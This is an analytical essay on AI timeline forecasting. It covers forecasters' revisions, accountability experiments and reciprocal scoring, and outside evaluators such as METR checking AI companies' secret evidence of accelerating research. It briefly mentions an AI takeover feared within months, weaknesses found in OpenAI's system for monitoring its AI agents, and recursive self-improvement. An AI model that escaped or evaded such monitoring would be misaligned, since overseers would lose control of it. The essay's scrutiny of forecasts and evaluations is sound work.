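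Kokotajlo said in August that he was slightly more confident because three methods had given similar dates. Three months later, METR released an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress that his model had given less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues said this estimate was the biggest reason they changed their forecast in November. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

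This history includes what looks like the predictable drift that sound forecasters should avoid. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines, and that he planned to revise his forecast within a few months, probably to somewhat earlier dates. He did so in April. If he had been stating the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, he should have raised it in December. He might reply that a median date can shift predictably even when the forecaster reasons soundly, or that he had not had time to work out how much the information should change his forecast. Either way, he told readers which direction he expected to revise, so they could adjust his date themselves.

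The other possible sign of drift came in November. Zvi agreed with the direction of the group's change but thought that many people were making up for failing to update earlier. He asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic, given what the AI companies had been saying for months. Anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' claims should have updated before it did. But someone who distrusted the companies could reasonably wait for an outside estimate, and Kokotajlo's model had clearly not predicted this one, which may be a fault in the model. Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

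The back-and-forth doesn't by itself show that the group was overreacting. Suppose a forecaster's probability for one milestone by the end of 2028 had gone from 50% to 30%, then to 55%, 65% and 85%. The squared changes add up to about 0.15. Augenblick and Rabin's rule also applies before the outcome is known, when the squared changes should add up on average to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*). Here it fell by about 0.12, from 0.25 to 0.13. So this path would produce headlines about a complete reversal, but its total movement is close to what a sound forecaster would expect. To run the test on the real forecasts, an outsider would have to read the probability of the same milestone by the same date, under the same conditions, from each of the group's published distributions.

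Lifland's older dates look more like a steady drift. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people with short timelines were more likely to go into AI safety and discounted their views for that reason. He then moved the date earlier five times in a row, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. He moved to 2050 partly because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He moved to 2035 partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines, which could mean that he had learned from them or that he had conformed. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038, so nobody can check whether the evidence at the time justified it.

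## Rewarding good process or good results: the experiments

An employer can reward forecasters for accurate forecasts, which psychologists call outcome accountability, or for careful methods, which they call process accountability. Forecasters will try to deliver whichever is rewarded, though those judged on their methods may only try to look careful. Psychologists have run experiments to find out which kind of accountability leads to better judgments.

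### Why evaluators distrust both

People who judge by results can mistake luck for skill. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

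The doctor knew the same things in both versions, so the ratings should have been the same. Outcome bias means letting a result change one's opinion of a decision when the result is not evidence of how good the decision was. Students who were asked said that results should not affect their ratings, but their ratings still changed with the results. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

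Judging by results is often reasonable, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is useful evidence when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Suppose half of all forecasters are careful and get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, while the other half are careless and get 50% right. A reader who knows nothing else about a forecaster should raise the chance that she is careful from 50% to 58% after one right answer, or lower it to 38% after one wrong answer. A reader who already knows from watching her work that she is careful should not change his estimate after either answer. Most readers of an AI company's forecast are more like the first reader, because they have not seen how the forecasters work.

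Scores can also be unfair or easy to manipulate. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five. He was wrong about the date but closer than most of his colleagues. They also describe managers at Heinz who got bonuses only if earnings rose every year, and who produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by prepaying for services. A forecaster can similarly choose easy questions, or call her misses "just off on timing".

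Blame for bad results may lead forecasters to change when they warn without getting better at forecasting. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers describe how critics blamed American agencies for missing the attacks of 2001, and then for the false alarm about Iraq. Suppose an agency scores the evidence of danger, and the scores average 0 when there is no danger and 1 when there is, each with a standard deviation of 1. If it warns whenever the score is above 0.5, it will catch 69% of real dangers and raise false alarms in 31% of safe cases. If it reacts to criticism by warning whenever the score is above 0, it will catch 84% of real dangers but raise false alarms in 50% of safe cases, and it will be no better at telling danger from safety. Similarly, an AI forecaster whose dates have been too late can move them all earlier, and she will seem to be a better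 forecaster until progress slows.

Judging by process avoids these problems but encourages conformity. Tetlock and Mellers warn that rules for good analysis can turn into rituals, as analysts work to convince superiors that they are rigorous. Reviewers who all think alike, or who fear someone senior, may approve a bad report that follows every rule.

### The early laboratory results

The early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who expected to explain their methods gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The researchers compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and also favoured process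 accountability, though they noted that accountability sometimes had no effect or made judgments worse.

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014), Patil, Vieider and Tetlock doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people in the process groups did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to reason in a way that almost anyone would accept. Organisations usually tell staff which methods they approve of, so an employee can follow the rules without asking whether they suit the case. The process groups also tended to get an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while the outcome groups often got only a bonus for being right.

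*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which the advantage of process accountability also depended on the task. It helped in simple tasks, where each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, as if every extra bedroom raised a house's price by the same amount. But it did not help in complex tasks, where the effect of one clue depended on another, as when a drug works only in patients with a certain gene. De Langhe and colleagues think that having to explain themselves makes people weigh each clue more carefully. In complex tasks, people do better by remembering similar cases, and explaining does not improve their memory.

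AI timelines look more like the complex tasks. Extra computing power is more useful to a company with better methods for using it, and AI that speeds up research makes both improve faster. But forecasters cannot rely on memory either, because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) later found no benefit even in simple tasks. Participants estimated how poisonous invented insects were from features such as leg length and number of spots. At random moments, some had to explain an estimate well enough for a stranger to reproduce it. This made them less confident in those estimates but did not change their accuracy in either kind of task. All participants were paid for accuracy, however, so explanations might still help people without that incentive.

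### The ten-month tournament

The largest experiment took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project, one of five competing teams, recruited 1,850 people. Between August 2014 and June 2015, it asked them up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015. All the participants took a 90-minute course that taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups.

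The researchers judged the outcome group only on Brier scores, which its members received about three times a month. They judged the process group only on how its members made their forecasts, and told them that bad luck could not hurt their scores. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process each counted for half.

Process scores ran from 0 to 100. To decide what to reward, the researchers searched three years of earlier tournament data for behaviour that went with accuracy. Half of the score came from four such measures:

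- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links she included in her explanations
- how many news stories she opened on the site
- how many of her comments she marked as especially useful

Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated this half, but not which behaviours counted. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment. About eleven of them rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for its usefulness and use of the course's methods, without seeing who had written it or what probability it supported. The researchers then corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient.

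To compare the groups, the researchers averaged the forecasts within each one and scored the averages.

| What the researchers rewarded | Average Brier score | How often an explanation led a rater to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Half outcome, half process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Neither | 0.41 | Not reported |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster scores 0.28 by giving a 63% probability to the outcome that occurs, and 0.33 by giving it 59%. Rewarding outcomes therefore gave a modest advantage over rewarding process. The advantage was only marginal when the researchers compared individuals rather than group averages.

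The score of 0.41 is harder to interpret because the researchers did not randomly assign people to that group along with the other three. Its members had joined a separate programme after press coverage of the tournament and had faced fewer entry requirements, so some of the gap may come from who joined rather than from accountability. They also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably explains little of the gap, since untrained forecasters judged on accuracy scored 0.27.

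The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, by protecting people from common mistakes, and to hold them back later. But individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. The outcome group's averaged forecasts also improved relative to the process group's as each question approached its closing date.

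The process group's last place among the three is surprising, because in every group the people who reported using the course's methods more were also more accurate. Perhaps the behaviour stopped being a good sign of skill once it earned points. Revising a forecast will probably improve it if the forecaster has learned something, but may not if she is trying to look diligent. The researchers also acknowledged that they had tested only one version of process accountability. For the first three months, the process group received examples of good explanations instead of their own peer ratings, so they had less to learn from than the outcome group did.

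Process accountability spread knowledge better than outcome accountability. Raters revised their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of revisions made the rater more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' explanations.

### What carries over to AI timelines

The tournament suited outcome accountability well. Its questions had clear answers, and forecasters learned their scores several times a month. Someone who forecasts an AI milestone for 2035 may wait nine years for a score, and people may then disagree about whether the milestone has arrived. The researchers thought their results were most relevant to questions 12 to 24 months ahead. The results are a good reason to score AI forecasters on next year's test results and revenue, but weak evidence that doing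 so will improve their forecasts for 2035.

The peer ratings would also be hard to copy for AI forecasts. Tournament raters could not see the forecaster's probability, and most presumably did not care which answer was right. Readers of AI forecasts often want a particular answer, and they could tell that an argument was for 2028 even if someone blacked out the date.

Forecasters also know what their readers want. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked people about controversial social issues. He told some that they would have to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to someone whose views they did not know. People who knew the listener's views shifted their stated opinions towards those views, while people who did not know thought about the issues in more complex ways. Tetlock and Mellers warn that intelligence agencies can encourage "sycophantic attitude shifting"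 if they reward analysts for satisfying politicians. A researcher whose funder expects AI by 2030 could drift towards 2030 in the same way, and requiring her to explain her reasoning to the funder might worsen the drift.

Accountability can also push people further apart when they answer to different audiences. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment simulating a meeting about an advertisement, in which managers who had to justify their decisions leaned towards the kind of information their own colleagues respected. Research departments tend to prefer numbers, while creative departments prefer empathy and personal judgment. If an engineer at an AI company and a sceptical professor both have to defend their timelines to their own colleagues, the engineer may bring more graphs and the professor more objections, and neither will have much reason to consider the other's evidence.

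Explaining a forecast probably does more good if the forecaster does not know her reviewers' views and has not yet announced a date. After that, having to justify the date may only make her better at defending it. But AI forecasting is a small field in which people publish their timelines, so qualified reviewers whose views are unknown are hard to find.

A funder who wanted both accuracy and useful explanations could reasonably adopt the hybrid group's approach, since that group came close to the outcome group in accuracy and to the process group in persuasiveness. The funder would still need something to score while waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve.

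### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. Organisers divide forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for dangers where forecasters may wait decades for feedback.

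In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares both about being right and about winning the prize. Her best forecast is then

(*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × her estimate of the others' forecast) ÷ (*α* + *π*)

where *α* is how much she cares about being right and *π* is how much she cares about the prize. If she thinks that the others will reach the same answer as she has, she will report what she believes. But suppose she expects an AI milestone in 2045 and thinks the others will say 2032. If the prize matters three times as much to her as being right, she will say 2035.

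The method can also reward laziness. If everyone expects everyone else to copy the first number in a web search, they will all do well by copying it. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputations and requiring them to contribute to their team's discussions, so that forecasters expect at least some of the others to do the work.

The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things that could be checked within a month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another, the reciprocal group, prizes for coming close to a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that they would award its prizes at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-prize group.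 On another measure, which covered each person's full range of likely outcomes, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the random-prize group.

This is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a skilled panel as to match the truth. But the superforecasters were the most accurate group on the main measure, so anyone who aimed at their forecasts was also aiming close to the truth. The experiment could not show what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

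In another study by Karger and colleagues, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted in August 2020 how many Americans would die from Covid-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. The teams did not communicate, but the method led them to rank the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of deaths were much too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

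Shared bias is a serious problem for AI timelines. Suppose two panels of 50 people make the same mistaken assumption, so they expect a milestone ten years too early on average. Individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of eight years. The two medians will typically differ by only about two years, and both will be about ten years too early. Recruiting more people will bring the medians closer together but won't reduce the ten-year error they share.

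The bias could just as easily favour late dates. Under reciprocal scoring against the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, someone who believed the chance was 30% would have done best by answering close to 2%.

Organisers could instead use several panels with different outlooks, such as AI engineers, economists and superforecasters, and ask people to predict each panel's answer. Karger and colleagues describe a similar proposal for rival schools of thought about China. A forecaster who can predict all three panels' answers at least understands why they disagree. Readers will see three dates instead of one, though they still won't know which panel is right.

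Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using evidence that others lack. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most of it. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reasoning does not apply to an unreleased model inside an AI company, because outsiders have almost no chance of finding it, however many of them look. An employee who had seen the model would score better by forecasting as if she had not.

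## Company forecasts and evidence that outsiders cannot see

An employee who has seen an unreleased model knows more about the next year of AI than almost anyone outside her company. She also works for a business that needs investors, and she has usually agreed not to discuss the model. AI companies are the hardest forecasters to judge because they have the most to gain from the dates they name and also hold the best evidence. They say they can't publish that evidence because it would help others build dangerous AI sooner. That may be true, but a company with weak evidence could give the same reason.

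### Whether someone could vouch for secret reasons

This problem came up in the 2019 comments on Jessica Taylor's essay, which opened with an organisation that kept its reasons for short timelines secret. A commenter called Vaniver gave an example about biological weapons. Alice believes they are a serious danger but will not discuss them in public, for fear of giving terrorists ideas. Someone who thinks she is exaggerating writes that such weapons are very hard to use and that countries should stop funding defences. Alice could refute this by explaining how to kill thousands of people, but she would rather lose the argument. People who expect AGI soon may be in her position if their reasons amount to advice on how to build it. Vaniver did not think secrecy should let anyone dictate what a group believes, but also thought it wrong to pretend that open discussion has no downsides.

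Taylor answered that Alice could tell her plan to Carol, an arbiter whom people generally trust, and Carol could tell the public how realistic it was. Vaniver doubted that such arbiters exist, because people often trust someone for private reasons, such as having met her and found her sensible. Taylor agreed that no one has everyone's trust, but thought that two people who disagree could look for a third whom they both trust.

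How much Carol's approval tells a reader depends on how likely she is to approve bad reasons and on who chose her. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's reasons are good. If Carol approves good reasons 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, her approval should raise the reader's estimate to 82%. But if Alice can consult three such arbiters separately and publish only a favourable verdict, she will get at least one approval for bad reasons about half the time. A published approval should then raise the estimate only to 67%.

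An arbiter also has a harder time judging evidence about timelines than about weapons. A biologist can say whether a recipe for a weapon would work, but experts who have seen the same public evidence about AI still disagree by decades. If Carol says the secret evidence points to 2029, her answer partly reflects her own outlook. She is more useful when she reports something narrower, such as how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving.

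### Publishing a forecast without the reasons

Even without Carol, Alice can publish her probability and keep the argument to herself, which at least lets people score her later. She can also say how much of her forecast rests on private evidence. For example, she might say that she would give AGI by 2030 a 30% chance on public evidence alone, but gives it 60% because of what she has seen at work. Her odds rose from 3:7 to 3:2, so the private evidence multiplied them by 3.5. A reader who gives AGI by 2030 only a 10% chance on the public evidence can apply the same factor and arrive at 28%. He can then use her private evidence without adopting her view of the public evidence, though he still has to trust that she weighed it properly. When Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines, he gave the direction but no such factor.

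If even the probability is sensitive, she can publish a hash of it, as a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wished more people would. She has to add a long string of random characters before hashing, and keep that string until she reveals the forecast. Otherwise, if she hashes the sentence "My median date is 2031", anyone can hash the same sentence with every year from 2026 to 2100 and see which one matches. She also has to post the hash somewhere that records the date.

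Readers learn nothing from a hash until she reveals the text, so it can't help anyone decide what to do now. She may also never reveal a forecast that turned out badly. If she promised a date for the reveal, readers could count silence as a failure. A company and its evaluator could likewise publish a hash of an entire unredacted report, so that people who read the report years later would know that nobody had altered it.

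### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is the closest thing to Carol so far. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic occasionally refused to provide information it thought too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics.

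METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Its main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. The index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

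That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choices about the analysis. Other choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

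Much of the case that AI development is accelerating depends on models that the public cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, when the model Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. That argument is much harder to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

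METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's contribution is then

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

which matches the figure that so surprised the AI Futures Project. But the same 80% gives about 1.2 if the true pace is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. The first number would hardly justify a new forecast, and the second would justify a more drastic one than the group made.

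Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and partly because speeding up employees does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on work that AI can help with and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the first half twelve times as fast but does not shorten the wait, she finishes a project only about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar adjustment to an earlier claim by the company, estimating that a fourfold gain in employee productivity would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. It guessed that employees had really become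 about 1.55 times as productive.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

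Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap. This is reasonable, since a list of the methods that doubled a company's progress is just the sort of thing Alice should keep quiet about. But McCandlish also said that the material was commercially sensitive, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions were for safety and how many were for business.

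The redactions do less harm than they would if Anthropic had written the report. METR saw the hidden evidence and based its conclusion on all of it, so readers need not trust Anthropic's selection of evidence. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR's own staff found the evidence hard to interpret. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team, and METR's view of what might hold progress back changed several times as it received more detail.

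Some people relied heavily on the report. Besides the AI Futures Project, Zvi lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano, who now thought that AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because if METR misread the data, everyone who relied on its report will be wrong too.

Zvi made only small changes. Anthropic's documents had already put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in September and then at 1.7, though readers who distrusted the company had reason to wait for an outsider's figure. Zvi also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

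The objections were mostly to the secrecy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Zvi wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would remove one of METR's difficulties, because Congress, unlike an evaluator, doesn't depend on the company to invite it back.

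### How independent the evaluator is

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Donations fund its work, and it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed survey of staff.

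Access to companies is a less obvious incentive than money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment calls. METR let companies withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

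Companies' right to withdraw without public notice matters more than the missing criticisms. Suppose ten companies take part, five have alarming results, and four of those five withdraw. Readers will see six reports, five of them reassuring, and all six could be accurate. Four companies appear in METR's report, and outsiders cannot tell whether any others took part and withdrew.

Evaluators also need employees who will speak to them candidly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its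 own interests first. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders have not seen the messages, so they can't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still tell it something he should not. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If an employee is unsure what she may tell an evaluator, she will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing. Outside checks at OpenAI did continue. Two weeks after the dismissals, METR published the results of a three-week test that had found several new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents.

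### Different words for different audiences

Anthropic's August risk report offers an unusual chance to compare a public statement with a private one. In the public version, as Benzinga (2026) described it, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

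The public sentence was probably true, and it agreed with the company's best guess. It still misled readers, as a driver would mislead a policeman by saying he was "not yet" doing 70 when his speedometer wavered around 69. Two is also the level that Anthropic's own safety policy associates with "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, read the November report and thought Anthropic had already passed that level.

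So Anthropic had reasons to prefer both a low figure and a high one. A figure below two spared it an awkward announcement about its safety policy, while a high figure would please investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its more striking numbers came out in June, in *When AI builds itself*. The paper reported that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited the figures and that they appeared days after the company had filed to go public. The August sentence is hard to read as salesmanship, but the June figures could be either salesmanship or candour.

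American law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits if suitable warnings accompany them, but the protection does not cover forecasts made in a company's first sale of shares to the public. A company preparing for such a sale therefore has a good reason to leave dates for AGI out of its prospectus, even if its leaders give them in essays and interviews. The omission is poor evidence that the leaders don't believe those dates.

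Companies can make much bolder claims to investors in private than they make in public. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be impossible to catch afterwards, which gave those investors a reason to invest immediately. Amodei has more often stressed the dangers of going fast when speaking to the public, and in September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. Someone can consistently believe that AI is a race worth winning and that everyone should go more slowly, but few listeners hear both views.

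### The record so far

The companies' forecasts are easier to assess when someone writes down the words before the date arrives.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported April 2023 | Anthropic, to investors | Makers of the best 2025/26 models "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | Several companies still compete at the front |
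| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Undecided |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, at a public event | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all of the code" in twelve | Missed on both dates |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to the public | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Disputable, since "intern" is undefined |
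| October 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to the public | "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | Not yet due |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic, to the public | A 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 | Not yet due |

In its forecast to the White House, Anthropic defined powerful AI as AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks. AI may well have reached the first standard in mathematics, where it has solved famous open problems. But METR found in October that AI was still speeding up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon do more alone. People will probably still be arguing about this forecast when its period ends next spring.

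The submission also cited Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as the source of its dates. Five months earlier, he had written in the essay that such AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The submission left out that caveat. Amodei may have become more confident in the meantime, but a White House official who read only the submission would not have known that he had expressed doubt.

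Anthropic's defenders sometimes overrate Amodei's forecast about code, and its critics sometimes underrate it. Taylor had already marked it false for 2025. In October of that year, Amodei said it had come true within Anthropic and at some other companies, a much smaller claim than he had seemed to make in March. Even that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code being added to its own products. Still, someone who in March 2025 expected nothing of the kind for ten years would have been much further from the truth. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders have mostly been too early, but not by much.

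Altman called OpenAI's dates internal goals and warned that the company might "totally fail" to meet them. A goal is a weaker claim than a forecast, since a manager can sensibly set a target she expects to miss. But Altman published the goals because of how they might affect everyone, and many readers took them as a prediction. OpenAI now says it is making strong progress towards the March 2028 goal, according to The Indian Express. It would help if the company said before then what the researcher has to be able to do.

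Clark's forecast is the only one in the table with a probability, which Futunn, an investor news service, quoted in June. His Brier score will be 0.32 if he is right and 0.72 if he is wrong, provided people can agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement.

### Whether Google DeepMind contradicted itself

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress within about six weeks. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the lab had found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. On 29 November, The News International reported in *Google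 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both claims can be true. Suppose new ideas have become harder to find, so that without AI the lab's researchers would make only 70% as much progress in a year as they used to. If AI makes them 1.43 times as productive, they progress as fast as before. The graph then shows a steady line, even though AI is responsible for nearly a third of the progress. The October finding was relative to the lab's own past, while Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing the lab with what it could do without AI. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster over the year, if each release is a smaller improvement.

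The two accounts conflict if the recent gains he had in mind were those of Gemini 4 Argon, because the October analysis attributed those gains to something else. He might also have seen new results since then. An interviewer could have cleared this up by asking which gains he meant and what he was comparing them with. Until someone asks, the October account deserves more weight, because it contained measurements and it is easy to speak loosely in an interview.

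Neither account undermines METR's finding about Anthropic. Two companies can progress at different rates, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what we would expect if some had sped up a lot and others hardly at all. Public evidence had also pointed to some acceleration before METR's report. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of it on three of the four measures it examined, and linked them to reasoning models. But it covered the pace of progress in general and did not show that AI was doing the research.

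### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has used the phrase about Anthropic more than once. Most recently, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he applied it to a plan Amodei published in November. The plan would require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside the leading labs and let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

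The charge has some force. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford evaluators who would be a financial burden to a small one, and a compulsory wait may benefit whichever company is ahead. Short timelines are useful to anyone who wants such rules soon. Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in October 2025, pointing out that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with revenues below $500 million from a California safety law. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for a company that sells to so many of them. This is a good answer about small companies but a weaker one about large rivals, who would not be exempt.

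Sacks has interests too, as an investor and as an adviser to a president who opposes robust regulation, and his motives are no better evidence about AI than Amodei's. The charge is a reason to trust Anthropic's word less when it asks for a law, but little reason to doubt evidence that METR collected itself.

Anthropic's private lobbying drew the opposite complaint. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* described the reaction. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already in Congress. It would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. A company trying to burden its rivals with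 regulation would probably have proposed a stricter bill.

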